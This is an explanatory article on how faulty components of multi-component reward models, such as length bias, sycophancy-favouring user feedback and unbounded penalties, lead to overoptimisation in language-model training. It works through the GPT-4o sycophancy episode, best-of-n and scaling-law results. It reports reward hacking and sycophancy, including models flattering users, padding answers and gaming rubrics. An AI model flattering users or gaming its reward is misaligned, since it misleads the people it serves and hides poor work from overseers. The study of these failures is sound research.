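# Flawed reward-model components and whether dynamic reweighting can compensate for them

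## What is a multi-component reward, and how can a component be wrong?

A multi-component reward is a training signal for a language model that combines several scores of the same response in a weighted sum. The scores may measure helpfulness, safety, factual correctness or brevity. Developers use such sums because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but partial measures are fairly easy to obtain. Each of these measures, or components, can be wrong, and training still pushes the sum up. The weights can stay fixed (static weighting) or change during training (dynamic weighting). How well changing the weights can compensate for a faulty component depends a good deal on the fault.

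In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the ChatGPT model GPT‑4o markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on 25 April, and OpenAI began to reverse it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", and that this signal had previously kept sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

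This is the company's own early assessment. It gives no weights and does not separate the effect of the feedback signal from that of the other changes. But it does describe two separate problems. A new component tended to favour agreement, and an older one lost influence at the same time. The checks before release did not catch the resulting sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy.

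### From preferences to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written π. Given a prompt x, the policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. The standard setup for language models treats a whole response as one action and gives it one reward (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Where no rule can compute that reward, developers train a second model to supply it. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then has to produce scores r(x, y) that fit these choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

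P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over all pairs, where y_c is the chosen response and y_r is the rejected one. Because this formula uses only the differences between scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss.

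In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. A common current algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares each with the group average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, works through an example with four answers to a mathematics problem, which receive rewards of 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.414. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 0.91, −1.51, −0.30 and 0.91, which set the direction and strength of the update.

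Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for true quality, which is what the designers want from a response. True quality cannot be measured directly, so experimenters represent it with human ratings, metrics not used in training, or a larger "gold" reward model.

### The weighted sum

With several components r₁, r₂ and so on, and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the combined reward is

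R(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)

and the policy maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, the model it started from. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to π_ref and the less freely it can change to increase reward.

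Multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten (own derivation). The ratios between the weights determine the direction in which training pushes, and their common size determines how hard it pushes against the KL penalty. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation removes the common size from R, so the ratios account for nearly all of the weights' effect. Either way, a new component dilutes the old ones even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the final behaviour, but it does not say whether the primary signal lost influence in this way.

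Current systems combine very different kinds of reward components. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes a mixture of fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that evaluate a response much as a human marker would. According to the report, rules cover only what a deterministic check can express, outcome reward models give steady scores but are easier to exploit, and generative reward models are harder to exploit but give more variable scores. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and, for tasks without a checkable answer, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference and penalizes excess length. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) adds length terms to a preference reward, with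 separate coefficients for the reasoning and the answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria (written checklists for a judge) in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, and notes that developers often document these practices only partly.

Some systems do not compute a single sum for each response. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single training stage that covers many kinds of task, including mathematics, code, safety and chat. In such a stage, the share of prompts from each kind acts partly as a weight. Lambert also describes a newer recipe in which developers train a separate specialist for each domain and then distil the specialists into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. Developers using this recipe still have to decide how much each specialist counts, but they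 do so at a later stage.

### Kinds of error

A component is misspecified when its scores differ from the quality it should measure in a way that changes which responses score higher than others. Adding the same offset to every answer to a prompt is therefore harmless, even if the offset differs between prompts. For example, if a reward model scored every answer five points too high, the four mathematics answers above would earn 6, 5, 5.5 and 6, and their advantages would not change (own calculation).

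Adding a constant to the reward causes problems when only some responses receive it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a language model to predict what a software environment will return. The judge model's scores range from 5 to 25, but the reward defaults to 0 whenever the judge fails to produce a valid score. Even the worst scored response therefore gets at least five points more than an unscored one, and adding a positive constant to only the valid scores would widen the gap.

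A component on the wrong scale ranks responses correctly but counts for too much or too little in the sum. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on the safe use of tools by AI agents, adds an alignment score between 0 and 3 to a format score between 0 and 2. It then subtracts a length penalty of (L − 400) / 400 for any turn longer than 400 tokens (the word fragments that models process), where L is the turn's length in tokens. The penalty has no upper limit, and at 1,600 tokens it reaches 3, the whole range of the alignment score (own calculation). Whether that is a fault depends on how long the agent's turns are in practice.

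*Qwen-AgentWorld* stretched a binary right-or-wrong check from 0–1 to 0–25, roughly the judge's range, to avoid this kind of mismatch. It then combined the two with weights of 0.9 for the judge and 0.1 for the check. The judge can move the total by 18 points, and the check can move it by 2.5, compared with only 0.1 before stretching (own calculation). Matching ranges is still a rough remedy, because a component's influence depends on its weight times the spread of its scores among responses to the same prompt. If all the responses get the same safety score, the safety component has no influence on that update, whatever its weight.

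Noise is error that averages to zero and is unrelated to the features of the response. Coding agents run their programs in sandboxes, isolated test environments that sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the agent. *GLM-5* records the cause of each failure and discards runs affected by crashes. If more than half the runs in a group remain, it fills the gaps with repeats of valid runs; otherwise it drops the group. Crashes don't fit the definition of noise exactly: their error doesn't average to zero, because they only lower scores. If a crash turns any reward into 0 with probability q, the expected reward is multiplied by 1 − q, which weakens the component but preserves the expected order of the responses (own derivation). This assumes that crashes are equally likely for all responses. If longer-running programs crash more often, the error depends on a feature of the response and is a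 bias.

Length is the standard example of a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces it to the preference data, where longer responses are chosen disproportionately often, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. It also lists other biases in current reward models, including overconfidence, agreement with the user, redundant whitespace and invented supporting details. Length bias can go in either direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for it with mathematics questions, whose answers can be shortened or padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, rewarded padding, while state-of-the-art reward models sometimes overcorrected and penalised it.

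Sometimes a reward has no component that measures an attribute the designers want. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a reward with four terms: a score that rises with length up to 50 words, the share of distinct words, a bonus of 0.3 for punctuation, and a deduction for answers under five words. Replacing the right drug with a wrong one in an answer can leave all four terms unchanged. The paper acknowledges that the reward does not measure medical correctness and that the method relies on earlier training for it.

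More elaborate components can have the same gap. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used strong judges to compare trained models with their starting models. The judges favoured the trained models when they used the rubric, but favoured the starting models when they didn't. No trained model won more than 37.6% of the comparisons made without the rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised verbosity, factual drift and irrelevance.

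Other components are valid only over a limited range. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which concerns invented facts in long answers, one version of the reward measured only whether an answer's sentences had factual support. In early runs with one model, responses shrank sharply within a few training steps, because very short answers contain few unsupported sentences. Among answers of ordinary length, those with fewer unsupported sentences are better, but these runs had evidently passed the proxy point, the value of a component beyond which raising it further lowers true quality. The researchers then added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge. Training beyond a proxy point is one route to overoptimisation, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls.

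Finally, a component may look sound on familiar material but fail on responses unlike its training data. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) examined an open-source reward model that had so far been trained only on web answers, summaries and synthetic instructions. On pairs of dialogues that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, it agreed with the human choice 57% of the time, not much better than chance. It scored harmless replies 0.85 points *lower* than harmful ones when other labelled features were equal. Its training data would hardly have exposed the problem, since summaries seldom differ in how harmful they are. Unfamiliar data may not fully explain the errors, though, because they also report misranking rates of 49% and 66% on two of the datasets the model was trained on.

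### Putting a size on a bias

The main purpose of that study was to measure how much a reward model pays for each feature of a text. Revel and colleagues took Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset, which holds 160,800 pairs of dialogues with a human choice between them, and used GPT‑4 Turbo to label every dialogue for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, the values that the dataset should teach. The other 17, among them eloquence and positive tone, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might pick up by accident. The researchers then fitted the equation

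r = αᵢ + Σ β_τ t_τ + ε

r is the reward for a dialogue, t_τ is 1 if the dialogue has feature τ and 0 if not, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each pair has its own constant αᵢ, which absorbs the prompt's effect on the reward. The coefficient β_τ is the number of reward points associated with feature τ when the other labelled features stay the same.

They fitted the equation before and after the reward model had trained on hh-rlhf. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, on a scale that ran from −8.5 to 6.2 after training. Training therefore instilled the wanted value but only reduced the unwanted one. In the equation fitted after training, a plain harmless reply scores 1.28 points higher than an eloquent harmful one (own calculation), but eloquence can decide which of two equally harmless replies scores higher.

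After training, the reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs. In 8% of pairs, the earlier version had been right and the later one was wrong. The data may explain some of these errors. GPT‑4 Turbo's labels did not separate the two dialogues in 73% of pairs. Where they did, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model had ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both had misranked. Either the human choices in the misranked group are often mistaken, or two separately trained models make a shared error, meaning that they misjudge the same responses in the same direction. The regression does not show which explanation is correct. The difference matters because one component can correct another's errors only where it does not share them.

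Revel and colleagues also had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone with the same meaning, and agreement with the human choice dropped to 71%. When the rewriting made a rejected dialogue more positive, the odds that the reward model would newly misrank the pair rose by 12%. The effect is modest, but it is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the text.

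The coefficients deserve some caution. *SEAL* (2024), a preprint, used two other language models to relabel a sample. These largely agreed with GPT‑4 Turbo about harmlessness, but for sentiment and eloquence the correlation fell as low as zero. The 0.81 coefficient therefore measures how strongly the reward model favors text that GPT‑4 Turbo labels eloquent. The reward model was also small, at 435 million parameters, and length bias is reversed in newer models, so its coefficients may not apply to them.

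### A flawed component or a real conflict

Two reward components can both be correct and still conflict. *From Refuse to Richness* also reports results for the model Qwen3-4B trained with each reward alone. With only the factual reward, grounding accuracy rose fastest, but coverage of the points that a good answer should include stayed at or below its starting level. With only the coverage rubric, coverage rose sharply and grounding collapsed. Both results could occur even if the scores were accurate, because a fuller answer makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong.

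Rewards for brevity and correctness can conflict in the same way. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made its model's reasoning much longer, a suspected sign that the model was exploiting the reward. A penalty that began at 8,000 tokens and cut the reward to zero at 16,000 made the reasoning much shorter, but accuracy on CL-bench, the paper's test of learning from supplied documents, fell from 24.6% to 20.91%. At least some of the extra reasoning had probably been useful.

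In a third case, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) pairs a safety reward with a compliance reward for sensitive prompts, to discourage needless refusals. Refusing a borderline request may deserve a full score for safety and zero for compliance. When sound components conflict, the best achievable outcomes form a Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no component can be improved without making another worse. Choosing the weights then means choosing among these outcomes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends making safety a hard constraint wherever possible instead of trading it off this way.

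One can tell a flaw from a conflict by testing each component against its own attribute while holding the other attributes fixed. *One Bias After Another* applies such a standard to length, holding that length should make no difference to the reward among equally correct answers. If two components both pass and still disagree, the conflict between them is real. The test needs evidence of true quality that does not come from the components under study, such as new human ratings.

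Human ratings have faults too, however. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on responses rewritten to exhibit a given feature. The models and judges diverged by more than 50% on vagueness and jargon but by only about 15% on structured formatting, so people largely share the models' bias toward structure. They also partly share the bias toward agreeable answers, so a check against human preference could miss a sycophantic component.

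Something like this seems to have happened with GPT‑4o. The thumbs-up data recorded what users liked, and users in the pre-release trial also liked the new model, so the trial may have had the same bias as the reward component. OpenAI's first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described desirable qualities, such as being supportive, that have unintended side effects. That sounds more like a conflict between sound aims, whereas the later account describes a reward signal that sometimes favours agreement. Both may be true. OpenAI withdrew the whole update and did not report a trial with a lower weight on user feedback, so we don't know whether different weights would have been enough.

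## How does an error in a reward model become behaviour?

A wrong score affects a model's behaviour only once training starts to favour high-scoring responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more probable. The resulting loss of quality depends on how large the errors are, which responses they affect, and how strongly training optimises for the score.

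### Two ways to lose quality

Let r be true quality and r̂ the proxy reward. The best policy is the one with the highest average quality, and the trained policy is the one with the highest average proxy reward, which is where training leads if it succeeds. E_best and E_trained are averages over the responses of these two policies. The quality lost by optimising r̂ instead of r is then (own derivation)

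E_best[r] − E_trained[r]

= E_best[r − r̂] + (E_best[r̂] − E_trained[r̂]) + E_trained[r̂ − r]

≤ E_best[r − r̂] + E_trained[r̂ − r]

The difference in round brackets is never positive, because no policy has a higher average proxy reward than the trained one. Dropping it therefore never makes the total smaller. The same steps work with a KL penalty on both policies, provided the loss includes the penalty too.

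The remaining terms are an undervaluation term, E_best[r − r̂], which is large when good responses score too low, and an overvaluation term, E_trained[r̂ − r], which is large when the responses selected by training score too high. Suppose the best answer to a question has a quality of 8 and a score of 7, while a padded answer has a quality of 5 and a score of 7.5. Training selects the padded answer and loses 3 points of quality. The undervaluation is 1 and the overvaluation is 2.5, so the bound on the loss is their sum, 3.5. The bound exceeds the actual loss by 0.5, which is the difference between the two answers' scores.

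The undervaluation term stays constant during training if the reward model is fixed, because the best policy doesn't change. The overvaluation term can grow, because it is an average over the trained policy's own responses, and training keeps moving that policy towards responses with high scores. An error that rarely matters for the starting model can therefore come to dominate.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) describes two types of reward hacking that correspond closely to these terms. In Type I, poor choices look better than they are, and the model gives them too much probability. In Type II, good choices look worse than they are, and a good starting model deteriorates. In the paper's analysis, both types arise from sparse data. If the preference dataset contains only one comparison involving a response, a single unlucky label can distort the whole procedure.

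They prove this with artificial problems that have only three possible responses, with true rewards between 0 and 1. For Type I, several common training methods lose more than 0.15 points relative to the best available policy, with a probability of at least about 10%. For Type II, the loss exceeds 0.1 with the same minimum probability, even though the starting model was already the best available. Some of these methods penalise divergence from the starting model, but this did not prevent either failure. The inequality above is broader than their analysis, because the loss is the same whether an overvaluation comes from an unlucky label or a systematic bias. The source does affect the remedy, since more data of the same kind would average out unlucky labels but not the bias.

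For a weighted sum, let rᵢ be the attribute that component i should measure and r̂ᵢ the score it gives. If the weights reflect what the designers want, the error of the sum is Σ wᵢ(r̂ᵢ − rᵢ), and the bound becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ (E_best[rᵢ − r̂ᵢ] + E_trained[r̂ᵢ − rᵢ])

For a given trained policy, each component's error contributes to the error in the combined reward in proportion to its weight (own derivation). Errors in opposite directions on the same response offset each other, and errors in the same direction add up. But changing the weights also changes the policy, which may then produce responses on which the components' errors are larger or smaller than before.

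### From points to odds

The bound limits the loss but doesn't show which responses become more common. For the objective with a KL penalty there is an exact answer, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, also use as their starting point. The optimal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For each prompt, one constant rescales the right-hand side so that the probabilities add up to 1. The odds between two responses therefore depend exponentially on the difference between their rewards.

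If a component with a weight of 0.25 scores a response 0.8 points too high, the weighted sum for that response is 0.2 too high. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the response's odds against any correctly scored response by e² ≈ 7.4. At β = 0.05, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 55 (own calculation). The same factors apply to a whole class of responses, such as padded ones, if the component scores them all too high by the same amount. If 1% of answers would be padded under a correct reward, about 7% are padded under the biased one at β = 0.1 and about 36% at β = 0.05.

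A bias with a small weight can still do harm, because the shift depends on the weight times the excess score, divided by β. The other components can counteract it only if they separate the responses by more than 0.2 points in the right direction. Two versions of an answer that differ only in padding may well get the same scores for correctness and safety, in which case the bias alone determines which version becomes more common.

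The formula describes the end point of training. A real run stops after a limited number of updates and may not reach that point, so the factors of 7.4 and 55 show where training is heading rather than its effect at a given step.

### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way of optimising against a reward model. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so the effect of an error is easy to calculate.

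Suppose that response quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. The reward model's scores then have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average, so the best-scoring of 16 responses scores, on average, about 2.5 points above the mean, while its true quality is only about 1.25 above the mean (own calculation).

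The factor of one half comes from a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. When quality and error are independent and normal, and the error averages zero,

expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

When true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, on average half of any lead in score comes from the error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

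In this case, expected quality keeps rising as n grows, but only half as fast as the score. Best-of-1,000 gives a score about 4.6 above the mean and a quality about 2.3 above it. Noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient but not harmful. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their formula, and infer that something other than well-behaved independent noise must have contributed to the decline they observed in their experiments.

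Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than those scoring somewhat lower. A rare fault is enough to cause this. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a quality of −3 but scores higher than any normal response, and everything else stays as above. The table gives the average true quality of the chosen response (own calculation).

| Candidates (n) | No error | Normal error | Normal error and rare fault |
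|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −1.05 |

When the reward model selects from 16 candidates, a faulty response appears only 1.6% of the time and does little harm. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one faulty response appears, and the reward model always selects one if it does. Quality peaks at around 50 candidates, then eventually falls below that of a response picked at random.

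That last step requires an error that is associated with bad responses. If the error is independent of quality, choosing by score can't do worse on average than choosing at random, because for any given error a better response is still more likely to be chosen (own derivation). Gao and colleagues give length bias as an example of an error that depends on the response, since selection can favour answers so long that extra length no longer makes them better.

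Khalaf and colleagues call reward hacking "inevitable" for best-of-n and similar methods, but the theorem behind this claim shows only that, as selection becomes stronger, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. Quality could therefore improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline throughout. Even the limit of one turning point needs a further condition, because if quality rises and falls repeatedly as the proxy score increases, the average quality under best-of-n can do so too (own derivation). The result is useful in practice where quality does have one peak, because a search with some measure of true quality can find it.

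The rise and fall also occurs with real reward models. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score stayed high. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on the same problems.

### Measuring overoptimisation

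Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this pattern carefully. The obstacle had been the expense of collecting the many human judgements needed to track true quality through a training run, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments.

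In nearly every case the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β_o d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β_o log d)

The coefficients α and β_o differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. (β_o is the paper's β, renamed here to distinguish it from the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β_o determines how soon the gains give way to losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and its predictions held up well when they tested it with n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at zero, so it cannot be right for very small distances.

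In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β_o) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β_o − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance (own derivation). Optimising any further makes the policy worse than the model it started from.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β_o. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so larger proxies helped mainly by delaying the decline. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started from a better position, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence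 and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The researchers' test of a KL penalty is directly relevant to the exponential formula above. Most of their runs had no penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence did not improve. The penalty therefore acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved from its starting point. The researchers warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

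They attribute the α term partly to ordinary noise, which makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the β_o term mainly to failures on responses unlike the reward model's training data. This is an interpretation, since the fitted curves would look the same whatever caused them. It agrees with the worked examples, in which independent normal noise slows the gains and only an error that depends on the response causes a loss.

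The gold model stands in for the people who label the data, so the experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from its labels. This is an important limitation when a component is misspecified. If the labellers reward flattery, the gold model and the proxy will probably both reward it too, and the curve will show no decline.

### What later work found

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the exponential formula so that the reward becomes β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt, and trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether overoptimisation still occurs with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, when models are trained to summarise Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven strengths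 of the KL penalty, and used GPT-4 to judge the results against summaries from the dataset.

The win rates rose and fell in much the same way. With weak penalties, the models usually performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain. The smallest model started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation.

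Length was one of the features these models exploited. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the implied rewards followed length more closely in small models and under tight KL limits. Their explanation is that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features available. If that is right, a stronger KL penalty can reduce the total change in the model while increasing the share that comes from length bias.

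How far one can safely optimise also depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true quality for a simplified model in which the qualities of different responses are independent and normal:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of log 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84, so for σ = 1 the ceiling is about 1.92 with plenty of data. In the example above, an error-free score gave 1.77 and the noisy one gave 1.25 (own calculation).

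Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), moving further from the starting model cannot raise the ceiling, because the data contain no more information about which responses are good. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise letting K grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate responses per prompt. The best gold score attained grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for the square root is weak there, though it is stronger for the larger proxies. Either way, the growth is very slow. Increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40% (own calculation). The experiments only selected among responses written by a fixed model, so they did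 not test policy training.

The paper does not discuss what this means for weighted sums, where all components act on the same policy and so share one KL divergence. At a given divergence, a component trained on a few thousand comparisons may have nothing more to contribute while one trained on hundreds of thousands is still useful. The proxy point of the combined reward therefore need not match that of any single component.

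*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines the proxy gap as r − r̂, the quantity in the undervaluation term. It attributes reward hacking to compressing many human aims into one score and then optimising that score hard. The survey calls the eventual decline a "structural guarantee", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Decline is common, but it does not occur in the example with normal noise, the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues allows steady improvement, and one of the configurations that Rafailov and colleagues tested showed hardly any decline.

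In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective brings about catastrophic outcomes. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. As in the measurements, outcomes improve and then worsen, but here they worsen much further.

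### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty is supposed to keep the policy near responses on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows (e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0), so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

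Kwa and colleagues prove that with a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. Such a policy makes extreme outcomes more frequent but keeps them rare. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the starting model. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before gains at least 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01 (own calculation). Best-of-16 needed a divergence of 1.84 to gain 2.5 points. Since 999 in 1,000 responses are unchanged, true quality barely changes.

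If error and quality are instead both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of true quality. The error's tail also matters when keeping only the responses whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average quality grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough, but falls back to the starting average if the error's tail is much heavier than quality's.

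A small weight does not protect against this. Multiplying a heavy-tailed error by 0.01 shrinks every value but leaves the tail heavy, so the theorem still applies to the weighted sum unless another component cancels the error on the same responses (own derivation). Limiting the size of the reward does help, as Kwa and colleagues point out. For example, a rule that can only return 0 or 1 cannot produce an enormous error.

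The evidence so far on whether real reward models have heavy tails is reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores looked approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but their distribution was harder to classify on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also searched directly for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain in average reward of less than 0.03.

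These two models are fairly small and several years old, and the scores can be light-tailed even if the errors are not, although Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. The theorem also shows only that harmful policies with a small KL divergence exist, not that training will find them. A more serious weakness is that the reassuring half of the theory assumes error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption, and a length bias is an obvious example.

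### Why a low training error is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on a fixed set of responses, which come at best from the starting model. This error can be misleading because the overvaluation term in the loss inequality is an average over the trained policy's responses.

The difference has an upper limit. Let ε² be the mean squared error on the starting model's responses, and let C be the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the responses of a policy π. C is 1 if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the starting model rarely gives. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, neither the overvaluation nor the undervaluation can exceed √C · ε, where C is calculated for the policy in question (own derivation). For best-of-n, C is n² / (2n − 1), or roughly n/2. With the same test-set error of ε = 0.1, a reward model can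 therefore overrate the choices of best-of-16 by up to 0.29 points on average, and those of best-of-1,000 by up to 2.2 points.

Huang and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable in the worst case. For any method of choosing responses, there is a reward model with mean squared error ε² for which the loss is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), where C now describes the better policy one would like to match. If that policy always gives an answer to which the starting model assigns probability 1/400, then C is 400, and with ε = 0.1 the loss can be half a point. For C = 16, it would be a tenth of a point (own calculation). A small average error therefore offers the least assurance about good answers that the starting model hardly ever gives.

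Pairwise accuracy, the share of human choices that a reward model predicts correctly, can fail to reveal the problem in the same way. In the best-of-n example, the fault affected one response in 1,000, so only about 0.2% of random pairs contain an affected response. Removing the fault would change the measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but at n = 1,000 it would raise the quality of the chosen response from −1.05 to 2.29.

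In experiments, greater reward accuracy has not always meant a better policy. Among DPO models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of a model's implied rewards and the quality of its summaries. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that judge short stories. At every size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered directly. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak rating from a gold model. More training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it worse at training a policy.

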